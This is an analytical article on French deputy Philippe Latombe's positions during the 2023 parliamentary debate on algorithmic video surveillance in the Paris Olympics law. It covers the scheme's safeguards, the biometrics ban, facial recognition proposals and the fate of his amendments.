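# Philippe Latombe on algorithmic video surveillance in the 2024 Paris Olympics law

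## The Olympics law and Latombe's part in it

Algorithmic video surveillance is software that analyses images from security cameras and alerts an operator to situations its users have defined in advance, such as a bag left alone on a platform or a crowd growing too dense. Its French critics call it VSA, short for *vidéosurveillance algorithmique*. The French parliament first authorised it in 2023, as an experiment, in a law on the 2024 Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games. Article 7 of the bill, which contained the provision, became Article 10 of the law.

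Philippe Latombe, a deputy for the Vendée from the centrist party MoDem, was among the most active speakers when the National Assembly debated Article 7 in March 2023. He supported the article but proposed changes to several of its terms.

Guillaume Vuilletet, the bill's rapporteur, told the Assembly's Law Committee that they were about to write the use of artificial intelligence on images into a statute for the first time. At the same meeting, which the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2023) records, the Ecologist deputy Jérémie Iordanoff said that one company, BriefCam, already equipped 200 French towns with such tools, although the law on their use was unclear. Vuilletet thought it better to regulate the tools than to accept whatever other countries built. The Communist deputy Stéphane Peu called the bill's article on algorithmic surveillance a Trojan horse, because the government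 had written in its own impact study that the scheme might become permanent.

### How the scheme works

Article 10 of the *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023 relative aux jeux Olympiques* (2023) allows the software to run on images from ordinary public security cameras and from cameras on drones and other aircraft. It may be used only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances create a particular risk of terrorism or of serious harm to people. The Games prompted the law, but a concert or a football match can also qualify. The authorities may use cameras in and around the venue, in public transport vehicles and stations, and on the roads that serve them.

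The term for these camera networks in French law is "videoprotection". Latombe defended the word on 22 March, arguing that "videosurveillance" means cameras in private spaces. The Ecologist Sandra Regol replied that the 1995 law had used "videosurveillance" for public spaces too, and that the name changed in 2011.

The first step is a decree. Before issuing it, the government must ask for the opinion of the CNIL, France's independent data protection authority, though it need not follow that opinion. The decree lists the "predetermined events" that the software may flag, names the services that may use it and sets the training that operators need. An impact assessment, covering the expected benefit and the risks, has to accompany it. The government issued the decree, no. 2023-828, on 28 August 2023, with eight events:

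- an abandoned object;
- the presence or use of a weapon;
- a person or vehicle going against the common direction of traffic;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- a crowd movement;
- too great a density of people;
- an outbreak of fire.

Deputies did not have this list when they voted. In March they were still arguing about "abnormal behaviour", and the Socialist Roger Vicot complained that the government wanted a blank cheque. The decree is more specific than he feared, since "abnormal behaviour" as such is not among the eight. That answers part of his objection, but not the complaint that parliament had left the choice to ministers.

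Next the state develops the software, commissions it or buys it. If it uses an outside supplier, it must give priority to firms that meet the security rules of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. The software must log its alerts automatically, allow for human control and be tested in conditions like those of real use. If it relies on machine learning, the training data must be relevant and representative. The state may keep a sample of real camera images for up to twelve months to improve detection, but must destroy it by the end of the experiment. Regol objected to this use of data, saying that the article turned spectators into guinea pigs. An administrative authority named in the decree then certifies that the software meets the requirements and publishes the certificate before any service receives the software.

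A prefect, the state's representative in a *département*, can authorise its use for a given event only after that. In Paris, the prefect of police makes this decision. The prefect must judge the use proportionate and publish a reasoned decision that names the event and the area. An authorisation lasts a month at most, and the prefect may renew it if the conditions are still met.

The software only produces alerts. It may not use facial recognition or biometric data, or link automatically to other personal data files. An operator looks at the images and decides whether to call the police, the gendarmes, the fire service or the security staff of the rail operator SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP. An alert alone cannot justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. Whoever runs the system keeps a register of what followed each alert, and the prefect receives a weekly report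 and informs the CNIL at least every three months. The authorities must also tell the public in advance that the software is in use, unless circumstances prevent it or the notice would defeat the purpose, which is a broad exception for a security measure.

### From the Senate to the Constitutional Council

The government put the bill through the accelerated procedure, which shortens its passage between the two chambers. The Senate passed it first, on 31 January 2023. The Assembly's Law Committee examined Article 7 on 8 March, and the full chamber examined it on 22 and 23 March. The amended bill then returned to the Senate, where it was registered on 28 March, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023). A joint committee of deputies and senators settled the differences. The Assembly adopted the agreed text on 11 April, according to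 an outside submission to the Constitutional Council in the file *2023-850 DC* (2023), and the Senate completed the adoption on 12 April.

Latombe had wanted the Constitutional Council to review the text. In the general debate of 20 March (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du lundi 20 mars 2023*, 2023), he argued that a referral before promulgation would be good policy because it would reassure the public and head off later court challenges that might delay the scheme until it was too late for the Games. Panot and Chatelain (2023), who led the opposition La France insoumise and Ecologist groups, submitted a referral on 17 April. Latombe was not among the signatories.

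The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld Article 10. The judges accepted that the software doesn't change how cameras collect images. But they found that systematic automated analysis greatly increases the amount and precision of information the authorities can extract, so the right to privacy calls for particular safeguards. They identified three in the law: the software can be used only at events at risk of serious harm (a risk to property alone is not enough), the prefect must give a reasoned decision that anyone affected can challenge before an administrative judge, and humans must remain in control at all times. The law doesn't list the events the software should detect, but the Council held that parliament could leave this to a decree, provided that the events chosen really do point to terrorism or serious danger.

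The Council attached one reservation, a reading of the text that the authorities must follow if it is to remain constitutional. Article 10 provides that a prefect "may" suspend or end an authorisation once the conditions for it are no longer met, but the Council ruled that the prefect must end it immediately. Latombe had told the chamber on 22 March that he was sure the Council would find nothing to object to.

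The Council also said that before making the scheme permanent, parliament would have to take account of the evaluation's results and weigh the intrusion on privacy against how well the software had prevented disorder. The Council could then review the scheme's constitutionality again. The president promulgated the law on 19 May.

### Latombe and the other groups

Latombe spoke on Article 7 for the Democrat group, MoDem's group in the Assembly and an ally of President Emmanuel Macron's party, Renaissance. He was also co-rapporteur, with Philippe Gosselin of the conservative Republicans, of an Assembly inquiry into the use of security images from public places to fight crime. The two had questioned the CNIL and studied whether cameras help prevent offences and solve cases. Their report was due at the end of March, so the chamber debated Article 7 without it.

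In the previous parliament, Latombe had signed a moratorium on facial recognition and opposed the government's "global security" bill, as he reminded the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du mercredi 22 mars 2023* (2023). But he saw nothing in Article 7 that harmed fundamental freedoms.

The governing majority (Renaissance, the Democrats and the centre-right Horizons group) and most Republicans backed Article 7. The far-right National Rally accepted the experiment but wanted it to end with the Games. La France insoumise, the Ecologists and the Socialists tabled amendments to delete the article, though the Socialists saw deletion as a step towards a rewrite limiting the software to abandoned luggage. The Communists also asked for its deletion, although they hoped to vote for the bill as a whole. Doubts about scope were not limited to the left.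 Acquaviva, Lenormand and colleagues (2023), in *Amendement no 209*, wrote for the small centrist group LIOT that the text went further than the Olympics, and Breton and Seitlinger (2023), in *Amendement no 264*, called the experiment unprecedented in France. Xavier Breton, a Republican who favoured stronger security for the Games, stressed that he was acting in his own name.

Critics of the law's scope could cite the government's original bill, which in the Sénat edition presents its security chapter as a means of protecting the Games and, more broadly, the large events that France hosts. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called the result a "pseudo-experiment". Deputies still rejected the deletion amendments by 90 votes to 26 and the Socialist rewrite by 72 to 25 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral 2e séance du mercredi 22 mars 2023*, 2023).

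Breton and Élisa Martin of La France insoumise also proposed waiting for the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, then under negotiation. Martin expected it in April 2023. Latombe replied that the European Parliament would probably not vote before the end of the year and that the rules would apply in stages from 2025. His estimate was much closer than Martin's, as the Parliament's final vote came in March 2024 and the first rules applied in February 2025. In committee he had gone further and overstated the delay, saying that a moratorium would last nearly three years and cover the Games. The amendment would have lifted the moratorium once the regulation was promulgated, and the EU published it on 12 July 2024, two weeks before the opening ceremony. His practical objection still holds, because two weeks would not have been enough to write a decree and test and certify the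 software.

Latombe told the Assemblée nationale on 8 March, according to its minutes, that the scheme's usefulness was not in question because France would need algorithmic tools. He said that methods that turn people and objects into geometric shapes, and can therefore track the density of a crowd or the distance between a traveller and a suitcase, already gave good results. The experiment would have to show whether the system worked for everything else. On 20 March he warned against "technological solutionism" and made his group's support conditional on an experiment limited in time and space.

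The people managing a crowd may need early warning, but that does not show that software will provide it. Latombe conflated the need with the software's ability to meet it when he treated its usefulness as beyond question, at least for crowds and luggage. He cited no study for the good results, and Peu had just told the committee that no scientific study had demonstrated the tool's effectiveness.

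Others on his side claimed much more. Sacha Houlié, who chaired the Law Committee, told the chamber that algorithmic processing could have recognised the abnormal behaviour of the lorry used in the 2016 Nice attack and prevented the killings. Philippe Pradal of Horizons said that artificial intelligence would have spotted the lorry. Latombe's own speech on the article, earlier the same day, dealt only with crowds. He wanted Paris to try out, as soon as possible, a kind of GPS for crowd management that the public research institute Inria had been developing for several years, to avoid a repeat of the deadly crush in Seoul in October 2022. Martin interrupted that it had not worked in Seoul. Latombe answered that the city did have algorithmic cameras but used them only in criminal cases, never to manage crowds. If he was right, the disaster is not evidence for or against the software, because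 nobody in Seoul had tried it on a crowd.

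## What the software may recognise: crowds, objects and the ban on biometrics

Latombe based his defence of Article 7 on the geometric methods he had praised in the Law Committee on the morning of 8 March. He said most algorithmic processing of video serves purely statistical needs, according to the Assemblée nationale. The software does arithmetic on points, so the identities of the people they represent do not matter. He returned to his two examples, the abandoned bag and the crowd, in the chamber two weeks later.

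### Points, distances and densities

To detect abandoned luggage, the software represents a traveller as one point and their suitcase as another, and pairs them. If the distance between the two points grows, the traveller may be abandoning the suitcase. Latombe said that an abandoned suitcase on a station platform means calling out a bomb disposal team and losing an hour.

To take invented figures, suppose an operator wants an alert whenever an owner stays more than five metres from a bag for a full minute. A traveller puts a suitcase down and walks to a kiosk 7.5 metres along the platform and 6 metres further back from its edge. The straight-line distance is √(7.5² + 6²), or about 9.6 metres. If the traveller is still there a minute later, the software flags the suitcase, and the operator can check the images to see whether its owner is queuing for coffee or has gone. None of this requires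 identifying the traveller or using facial recognition.

The software still has to track the same traveller. When someone walks behind a pillar and three people come out on the other side, position alone may not show which of them owns the suitcase, and the software may have to compare their coats or builds. A simpler system could avoid this problem by flagging any motionless object with nobody near it, but Latombe described one that pairs each bag with its owner.

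Crowds are easier in this respect, because the software only has to count people. On 23 March, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2023), Latombe told opponents to stop calling this biometrics. He said the aim was to know how many people were standing on each square metre, in order to tell when the pressure between them might cause an accident. He said the risk was high from six people per square metre.

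Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a camera covers 200 square metres of a station concourse and the software counts 1,000 people. The average of five per square metre is below Latombe's threshold. But if 350 of them are crowded into the 50 square metres in front of a closed gate, the density there is seven per square metre, while the other 650 average just over four. A useful system therefore has to divide the scene into zones and calculate the ground area of each, but it still does not have to tell one person from another.

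Latombe added that the next step was to find out which human behaviour can set off a crowd movement, which goes beyond counting. Researchers from Inria, whose crowd-management tool he wanted at the Games, were filming at the metal festival Hellfest to train their algorithm. They would make it open source if it worked. Yet in the same speech he denied that anyone was using the festival to train algorithmic video surveillance. The distinction is hard to see, since Article 7 would authorise, among other things, software that measures crowds from camera images.

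Describing people as single points also suits some uses much better than others. To detect someone lying on the ground, software may locate the joints, such as elbows and wrists, and draw lines between them to get the rough shape of a body. Gosselin and Latombe (2023) reproduce this explanation from the DPSIS, the government body that coordinates security innovation, in their parliamentary inquiry report, *Rapport d’information sur les enjeux de l’utilisation d’images de sécurité*. Ugo Bernalicis, a deputy from La France insoumise, had joked in the chamber that the software could apparently detect a crowd without arms or legs. His objection holds for falls, because this method depends on the limbs. Five weeks after Latombe told the committee that the vector methods gave good results, he and Gosselin also rated abandoned objects and crowd movements as relatively complex to detect.

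### The wording of the ban

When some deputies doubted the minister's assurances on 23 March, Houlié replied that they could at least believe the law, then read out the ban. The processing may not use biometric identification systems, biometric data or facial recognition. The final law also forbids automated matching, interconnection or linking with other processing of personal data. Vuilletet credited the Senate with making the ban explicit.

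These prohibitions overlap but cover different practices. The ban on biometric data applies even when the software is not trying to identify anyone. The ban on linking stops the system from checking an image against a police file by itself, but the word "automated" means it does not cover an operator who checks a file by hand.

Paul Molac of LIOT presented a colleague's amendment to add a ban on any information that would allow automatic recognition of an individual from physical, biological or behavioural characteristics. He admitted that the article already seemed tightly restricted. Houlié called the addition redundant, and the chamber rejected it.

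### What counts as biometric

The scope of the ban depends on the definition of "biometric", which the two sides argued about from the same text. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2023) records that, in committee on the evening of 8 March, Bernalicis read out the CNIL's definition of biometrics as computer techniques for automatically recognising an individual from physical, biological or even behavioural characteristics. He said the software would be biometric because it would detect behaviour from people's bodies and movements, so the bill would forbid what it authorised. This suited him, because he expected the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net to win any case it brought against such a system, unless the majority defined biometrics differently.

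On 23 March Latombe read the same definition back to him, and Regol called out "behavioural" when he reached the word. Latombe relied on the rest of the sentence, arguing that biometric techniques recognise an individual and that biometric data make it possible to identify a person. To check whether someone is standing next to a suitcase, he said, the software only has to distinguish a human being from a seagull, a goat or an elephant. He said that Article 7 did not deal with biometrics and that his group would oppose any attempt to add such techniques to the bill.

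Latombe had the better reading of the definition, which requires both that the software use a certain kind of trait, such as behaviour, and that it recognise a person. Software that detects someone walking the wrong way uses behaviour but does not recognise anyone. Bernalicis told the chamber that the CNIL counts detecting a behaviour as biometrics even when nobody identifies the person, but the definition he had quoted two weeks earlier does not support this. He had also just conceded that identifying people would mean comparing the images with something like the police's criminal records file or the identity card register.

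His other argument is harder to answer. He said he had found a document by La Quadrature du Net fairly convincing, and that suppliers themselves claimed their software could pick out someone in a red hooded sweatshirt and retrace that person's route. Such software singles out one individual from everyone else in view, by clothes or gait, even without identifying the person by name.

A sweatshirt is not a physical, biological or behavioural characteristic, so software that follows one may fall outside the definition. Gait falls within it if it is distinctive enough to recognise one person. Latombe did not discuss this distinction. He replied that Article 7 excluded biometrics, meaning all the techniques Bernalicis had just described, which would put the red sweatshirt under the ban as well. Darmanin said instead that the software could flag only predetermined events, and that the law did not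 allow anyone to use it to follow a person after the fact, even though this was technically possible. The minister's answer is safer because it holds whether or not a sweatshirt counts as biometric, but it depends on the list of events, which ministers write.

The tracking that Bernalicis described was plausible. The national police told Gosselin and Latombe that artificial intelligence could help an operator find the same object or person again within a short period. The police were also working with the gendarmerie and the Paris police on software to help investigators search recorded footage. Darmanin said that some towns already had software that could search recordings for a white van or a red hood, and that they used it when a prosecutor asked. Article 7 covered none of this, because it dealt only with live alerts.

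Regol was more worried about faces. She told the chamber that the software analyses the whole body, so it will process faces along with arms and torsos even if the operator sees them blurred. One French supplier had great difficulty explaining how it would avoid this. She was probably right that the software takes in the pixels of a face. But the GDPR counts those pixels as biometric data only after technical processing that makes it possible to identify the person uniquely, and a head count does not do that. Her objection is stronger as a point about checking, because the camera captures images that could be used for facial recognition and a passer-by cannot see what the software does with them.

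The CNIL had concerns about the software even without biometrics. It told Gosselin and Latombe that "augmented" cameras, its term for cameras coupled with such software, changed both the scale and the nature of surveillance. They affected personal data more than ordinary cameras did, even if they identified nobody. The CNIL also considered systems that produce only aggregate figures generally less intrusive than those that lead to decisions about individuals. By that standard, crowd density was Latombe's best example, and the suitcase with its owner was a weaker one.

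### The "double impossibility"

In committee, Regol's amendment CL385 had also proposed fines of up to 10% of turnover for companies that supplied facial recognition despite the ban. She said that with some products, a user could switch on facial recognition with a single click and erase the data if inspectors came. Iordanoff had said the same about BriefCam that morning.

According to the Assemblée nationale, Latombe opposed the amendment because he considered the text already clear. He also argued that facial recognition requires comparing faces with files, that the state held the only existing files, and that nobody could use them for this purpose because the law forbade facial recognition. He called this a "double impossibility", technical and legislative. He added that no software capable of facial recognition or biometrics would receive its certificate of conformity.

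Regol asked why, if no company was going to use facial recognition, the committee would not provide for sanctions just in case. Latombe had shown that the law prohibited facial recognition, but he had not addressed the consequences of breaking the law, which were the subject of her amendment. The committee rejected the amendment.

The certificate was his better answer, since it could keep a product from reaching the police at all. But he may have promised more than the law provided. The law forbids the software to use or process biometrics, but it does not require that a product be incapable of doing so. Whether a supplier would lose its certificate over a dormant function therefore depended on how strictly the certifying authority read the rules. The certificate also applied only to software for the experiment, so it offered no protection against what towns had already installed.

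So the legal half of the "double impossibility" holds, at least within the scheme. The technical half is much weaker, because the state, which held the large files of faces, would also be running the experiment. The police and gendarmerie already used facial recognition to compare photographs from investigations with those in the TAJ, the shared criminal records file. Gosselin and Latombe cite a Senate report that says the national police used this tool 498,871 times in 2021 and the gendarmerie 117,000 times. An earlier parliamentary report counted 8 million TAJ entries with photographs in 2018.

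Pascale Léglise, the interior ministry's director of legal affairs, told the inquiry that nobody could use the TAJ to analyse a live video stream and identify someone. That is a technical limit of that one system. When the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the tool in April 2022, it relied instead on the fact that the rules did not authorise the police to collect images of people in the street or to compare such images with the file.

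Facial recognition does not need a state file either, since any collection of photographs will do. In 2019 Nice tested Israeli software at its carnival with 5,000 volunteers, and one test was to find a person of interest in a crowd. The supplier, now called Oosto, demonstrated its product to Latombe and Gosselin in Israel on 15 March 2023, a week after Latombe had spoken of a double impossibility. According to Gosselin and Latombe, the software runs on existing cameras, lets customers draw up their own lists of faces, and can follow a person live and identify the people that person meets.

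The same inquiry lends some support to Regol's claim about products with facial recognition built in. The people the two deputies interviewed regularly named BriefCam and Oosto as companies with a mature facial recognition product. The function already existed, so giving it to BriefCam customers required no technical breakthrough. The interviews don't confirm that users could activate it with one click or wipe the evidence, and neither Regol nor Iordanoff told the committee where that information came from.

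### What Latombe and Gosselin recommended

The Law Committee authorised publication of the inquiry's report, no. 1089, on 12 April, the day after the Assembly adopted the Olympics bill. The report contains 41 recommendations and draws on 47 hearings over six months.

Gosselin and Latombe thought Article 7 balanced operational needs and safeguards, but regretted that the government had presented it too late for the Rugby World Cup in autumn 2023. They wanted ANSSI to audit the camera systems that would run the software. They also wanted evaluators to judge fixed and moving cameras separately, because software on a drone can have difficulty distinguishing the camera's movement from the crowd's. They favoured French or European products and asked for a standard method of evaluating trials and proper information for the public. In Reims, where the defence company Thales had tested software in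 2020 and 2021, the city had apparently told neither the residents nor the municipal council.

They went well beyond Article 7 on facial recognition. They said France urgently needed to legislate, without waiting for the European regulation, and treated searches of recordings differently from live use.

For recorded footage, they proposed a two-year trial in the jurisdictions of five courts. Police could use facial recognition on footage from public places to retrace a suspect's movements in a judicial investigation, with a magistrate's authorisation. The CNIL would follow the trial throughout, and the evaluation would have to report biases and false matches.

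Live use would be open to the security forces in only three situations:

- an extreme emergency in which they were looking for people who had committed, or were suspected of, terrorism or attacks on the fundamental interests of the nation;
- the search for a dangerous individual in the most serious organised crime cases;
- the search for an abducted child or the abductor, once a prosecutor had triggered France's child abduction alert.

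The judicial authorities would supervise each use, and the security forces would have to prove that no less intrusive method would work. An authorisation could last at most 144 hours (six days), and nobody could renew it without new evidence. The system could keep only its alerts and false positives.

The two deputies rejected several wider uses of facial recognition. They thought local authorities should not install it on their own cameras, and that transport operators should not do so for the time being. They also opposed police using it to keep public order, whatever the type of camera. Because the technology only estimates the probability of a match, they opposed prosecutions based on its results alone. They supported letting the two national forensic laboratories use it to confirm comparisons that experts had made by eye.

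Gosselin and Latombe were critical of the facial recognition that France already had. The justice ministry estimated that the TAJ was missing more than a million updates a year, and a magistrates' union told them that police were feeding photographs from social media into the software outside any legal framework. They therefore recommended updating the whole file and requiring police to record where each photograph came from. Several people had suggested adding facial recognition to the separate file of wanted persons, but Gosselin and Latombe were reluctant to do so until these changes were made.

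Latombe and Gosselin made these recommendations jointly, and their chapter on facial recognition records no disagreement between them. The position is notable for Latombe because he had signed a moratorium on the technology in the previous parliament. It is consistent with what he told the chamber on 23 March, when he ruled out biometrics in the Olympics bill, because he and Gosselin proposed separate legislation with judicial control that Article 7 did not provide.

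But it does make the opposition's suspicions easier to understand. Martin had told the committee that two senior officials had described a step-by-step approach to facial recognition, for reasons of social acceptability. She could now point out that one of the article's main defenders wanted a law on it. The proposals also weakened the technical half of Latombe's argument. Five weeks after calling facial recognition technically impossible under the scheme, he was recommending its live use on public cameras. The main practical limit he and Gosselin mentioned was that it would work only where cameras produced good enough images.

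## The safeguards he proposed and what became of them

Latombe thought the ban on biometrics was already clear enough. His own amendments to Article 7 dealt with people's right to object, the data for training and testing the software, the bodies that would check it and the companies that would sell it. Several were probing amendments, which deputies table to make the government state its position and then usually withdraw.

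The table lists the safeguards he tabled or presented, except for two on the end date. It also includes one he co-signed. Amendments with numbers beginning with CL are from the Law Committee's meetings of 8 March, and the others are from the chamber's sitting of 23 March.

| Amendment | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CL413, no. 397 | Raise the question of who may set aside the right to object | He withdrew both |
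| CL414, no. 398 | Make the government say whether the machine-learning safeguards required a result or only an effort | He withdrew both |
| CL415 | Have the state supply datasets for training, testing and finding bias | He withdrew it |
| CL416 | Give the Paris video ethics committee legal status during the Games | The Law Committee rejected it |
| CL417 | Allow longer reuse of camera images for training | It fell when CL506 passed with his support |
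| CL418 | The minutes give no subject | He withdrew it without debate |
| No. 399 | Abolish the declaration of interests that suppliers had to file | He withdrew it in favour of no. 400 |
| No. 400 | Change the same obligation (Regol called it a relaxation) | The chamber adopted it |
| No. 757 (co-signed) | Favour suppliers beyond the reach of non-European law | The chamber adopted it, 45 to 7 |

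Both amendments that passed concerned suppliers. Some amendments in the table are not safeguards in the usual sense, since CL417 extended the use of people's images and no. 399 would have reduced what suppliers had to disclose.

### The right to object

The GDPR lets people object to the processing of their data, but a member state can restrict that right through a "legislative measure". The majority disagreed about what kind of rule should restrict it in France. A statute would apply to every image for the whole experiment. A decree would also set a single national rule, but the CNIL would give an opinion on it first. If prefects decided, the right could apply at one event and not at another, and a judge could assess each order separately.

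CL413 would have stated in the law that the right did not apply. According to the Assemblée nationale, Latombe told the committee that he did not want this and had tabled the text to find out where the rapporteur and the government stood. He said a suspension by statute would have to be absolute, which he considered far too great an intrusion, and his group preferred the administration to decide case by case. Vuilletet answered that the GDPR and the French data protection act of 1978 already allowed the government to restrict the right by regulation, and that the government planned to do so by decree.

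Regol called the amendment very dangerous. Latombe had just disowned the position she was attacking, but it was in his text, and the committee could have adopted only the text.

He returned to the question in the chamber with no. 397. He said it could be useful to keep the right to object in some cases and drop it in others, and asked that each prefect's order decide. He gave no example of either. Software that does not identify people cannot be used to pick out those who have objected, so about the only way to respect an objection is to offer a route the software does not cover. A prefect could require that at a festival with several gates, but hardly in a metro station. This is a reason to decide locally, though Latombe did not give it.

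His other concern was constitutional. Article 34 of the French Constitution requires the fundamental guarantees that citizens have in exercising public freedoms to be set by statute, and the Constitutional Council can strike down a law that leaves such a matter to the government. Under the GDPR's preamble, a "legislative measure" need not be an act of parliament unless the country's constitution requires one. Latombe said the Council of State accepted decrees and even the orders of local authorities. He still wanted parliament to discuss the question and openly choose to leave it to the administration, so that the Constitutional Council could see from the minutes that the choice was deliberate.

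Éric Bothorel of Renaissance had tabled a rival amendment, no. 699, in favour of a decree, which he said the CNIL had recommended. Houlié thought Article 34 protected the guarantees themselves but not the details of how people exercise a right to object. Darmanin added that the CNIL would examine the decree. Latombe then offered to withdraw his amendment if a statement in the minutes was enough. Otherwise he would ask deputies to vote against his own group's text, an idea he admitted was "baroque". He withdrew his amendment and promised to support Bothorel's, but Bothorel withdrew that too.

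So the chamber never voted on the question. Latombe had also given up his original position. He first asked for a decision in each prefect's order, but by the end he wanted the minutes to record that parliament had chosen a decree, the option Bothorel and the government wanted. The exchange also achieved little as a constitutional precaution. If Article 34 reserves the question for statute, a remark in debate cannot transfer it to the government, and if it does not, the remark was unnecessary. At most, the minutes are some evidence of what parliament meant.

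### Getting ministers on the record

Latombe had explained this approach early on 8 March, while presenting an amendment to Article 6 on whether cameras could record sound. He said his group had tabled several probing amendments because the debates would matter if the Constitutional Council reviewed the law. He made two similar requests about Article 7 without tabling anything.

Latombe's first proposal concerned the word "loyal", which the article applied to the handling of training and test data. The French version of the GDPR uses this word where the English version says "fair". Latombe pointed out that in criminal law the courts recognised a principle of loyalty, although the code of criminal procedure did not state it. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he asked ministers to define the word in the chamber so that the decrees would respect the spirit of the law. On 23 March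 Houlié relied on the phrase "loyal and ethical" to oppose an explicit ban on discrimination, but did not define it. Bernalicis objected that a rational and objective criterion can still discriminate. The chamber rejected the ban by 46 votes to 10.

Latombe's second request was that a minister give examples of when the authorities could use the software without telling the public. He supported this exception, whose wording came from the GDPR and from a text that had already passed constitutional review, and he told opponents not to claim that the authorities would systematically invoke terrorism. Vuilletet, who admitted he had hesitated for a long time over the exception, gave the example of a drone sent up to check a bomb threat. In the chamber, Houlié said that the exception was aimed at terrorism and later that it concerned cameras on aircraft. Darmanin opposed deleting it but gave no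 example. Vuilletet's and Houlié's answers are narrower than the law, which mentions neither terrorism nor aircraft, so they would help someone challenging a secret use at an ordinary concert. But they came from the committee's side, not from a minister as Latombe had asked.

His attempt to clarify the safeguards on machine learning went worse. French law distinguishes an obligation of result, which a party breaches if it fails to achieve the outcome, from an obligation of means, which it breaches only if it fails to make a proper effort. If new training caused fall-detection software to flag people in wheelchairs by mistake, the state would be at fault under an obligation of result simply because the bias existed. With an obligation of means, it could argue that it had chosen the data carefully and tested the software properly.

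Latombe told the committee that software which keeps learning can change after approval. An obligation of result would therefore mean abandoning any algorithm that no longer met the original conditions, and the CNIL would need the resources to keep checking. His group leaned towards this stricter option, even if some systems would then perform less well. But his amendment CL414 would have added the words "as far as possible", which, as Vuilletet pointed out, moved the text towards an obligation of means. Latombe withdrew it, saying he had wanted to be sure they were approving an obligation of result.

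Latombe presented amendment no. 398 in the chamber and asked Darmanin to confirm that the obligation was one of result. According to the Assemblée nationale, the minister said he could reassure him that it was an obligation of means. Darmanin suggested that the joint committee might clarify the point. Latombe agreed, repeated that an obligation of result suited his group, and withdrew the amendment. He had hoped to put the more protective reading on the record but instead obtained a minister's statement in favour of the weaker one. The government's lawyers could now quote that statement, though a court need not follow it.

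### Source code or test data

La France insoumise, the Ecologists and the Socialists tabled several amendments on access to the software's code. Bernalicis argued that without the code, people could discover bias only after the fact, for example by noticing that operators always watched people in hooded sweatshirts. He also said openness improves security, since large companies let friendly hackers examine their code and reward them for finding flaws. Vuilletet replied that publication would help anyone who wanted to hack the software or get round it. Houlié added that no company would develop a product whose code it had to give away, and said he suspected this was the opposition's aim, which Bernalicis cheerfully admitted.

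Latombe preferred testing what the software did to analysing its code. He wanted a French equivalent of NIST, the US standards institute, which he said ran algorithms on a known dataset and knew exactly what they should and should not pick up. In his view, the CNIL could run such tests without having all the code. Experts had told him that analysing code took days or even months, and he said a company like Google could easily hand over its code because it would have changed by the next day.

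For detecting bias, he was largely right. A machine-learning system's behavior depends heavily on numerical values learned from examples, and reading the program around them may reveal little. Suppose testers show fall-detection software 1,000 clips of people walking unaided and 1,000 of people on crutches, none of whom falls. If it raises 5 false alarms for the first group and 60 for the second, the test has revealed a twelvefold difference that would be very hard to find in the code. Regol had raised this kind of concern in the debate, presenting an amendment on the risk that the software would treat disabled people's movements as abnormal.

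But a test can reveal an error only if the dataset includes cases that trigger it. Without the clips of people on crutches, the testers would see an error rate of 0.5% and might well approve the product. A test also cannot reveal a function that the supplier has switched off beforehand, which was what Regol feared with facial recognition. An inspector with the full code has a better chance of finding such a function, or a rule that triggers an alert for every white van, provided that the police are running the same version. So Latombe claimed too much when he said that running an algorithm on a dataset could prove that it was free of bias and could not lead to discrimination.

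Latombe told the committee that published code would go out of date as the software learned. The results of a single test would also go out of date, so either method needs repeating.

On 23 March, Bernalicis admitted that in committee he had confused the code with its purpose, its settings and the databases connected to it. He now said that much of the code in such systems was already open, and that what mattered was what users told it to look for. It makes more sense to publish the settings than the code, because the settings determine whether a hooded sweatshirt sets off an alert, and the authorities could publish them without giving away a company's product.

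Vicot's compromise amendment, no. 155, would have given the full code to the CNIL alone, before it issued its opinion on the decree. The objection about helping terrorists hardly applies to this proposal, and the CNIL could have combined inspection of the code with Latombe's tests. Houlié answered that the CNIL had not asked for the code, and the chamber rejected the amendment.

Latombe welcomed Inria's plan to make its crowd-management tool open source, but he opposed requiring everyone to publish their code.

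However, his alternative did not get into the bill through his own amendment, CL415, which would have required the state to give suppliers extra datasets for training, testing and detecting bias and errors. Latombe reasoned that if the state had to rely on private companies, it should give them what they needed to fulfil an obligation of result. Vuilletet found the wording too broad because he thought only developers working for the state should receive such data, and Latombe withdrew the amendment. That morning, Latombe had told opponents that the article already provided for standardised datasets under CNIL control. In fact, it only required in general terms that test data be relevant and representative, which is presumably why his group had tabled CL415.

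Latombe got the change he wanted on training images, but through an amendment by the rapporteur, Vuilletet. The bill let developers use real footage only until its normal deletion date, after one month for fixed cameras and seven days for drones. Vuilletet's amendment, CL506, let the state select samples and keep them for as long as was strictly necessary to improve the software, until the end of the experiment at the latest. Vuilletet wanted to use images from the autumn 2023 Rugby World Cup to help prepare the software for the Games. Latombe said that his own amendment, CL417, had the same purpose but that Vuilletet's wording was better. Martin and Bernalicis objected that companies would improve their products with images of people who had not agreed to this and would receive nothing for it. Vuilletet said that suppliers could not resell the data, but this did not answer the objection,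 because they could still sell software trained on it. The final law allows samples to be kept for up to twelve months, which is long enough to cover the gap between the Rugby World Cup and the Games.

### Who would check the software

Vuilletet had proposed in CL458 that the CNIL carry out its role "in connection with" ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency. Latombe also asked whether one would be subordinate to the other, and what would happen if the CNIL approved a product and ANSSI did not. He suggested that it might be better to require both opinions. Vuilletet ruled this out, replying that ANSSI would not issue an opinion but would be at the CNIL's disposal to check that the software was secure. The committee adopted CL458.

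CL416 would have added a third body, the existing ethics committee for Paris's public cameras. The committee had members from user groups and associations, and its main task was to see that the authorities respected an ethics charter. Latombe wanted to give it legal status during the Games so that it could check data processing against the charter and make sure residents could actually access their data. He said the committee knew the city's camera network, already worked with the police prefecture, and could bring a different view from the CNIL's.

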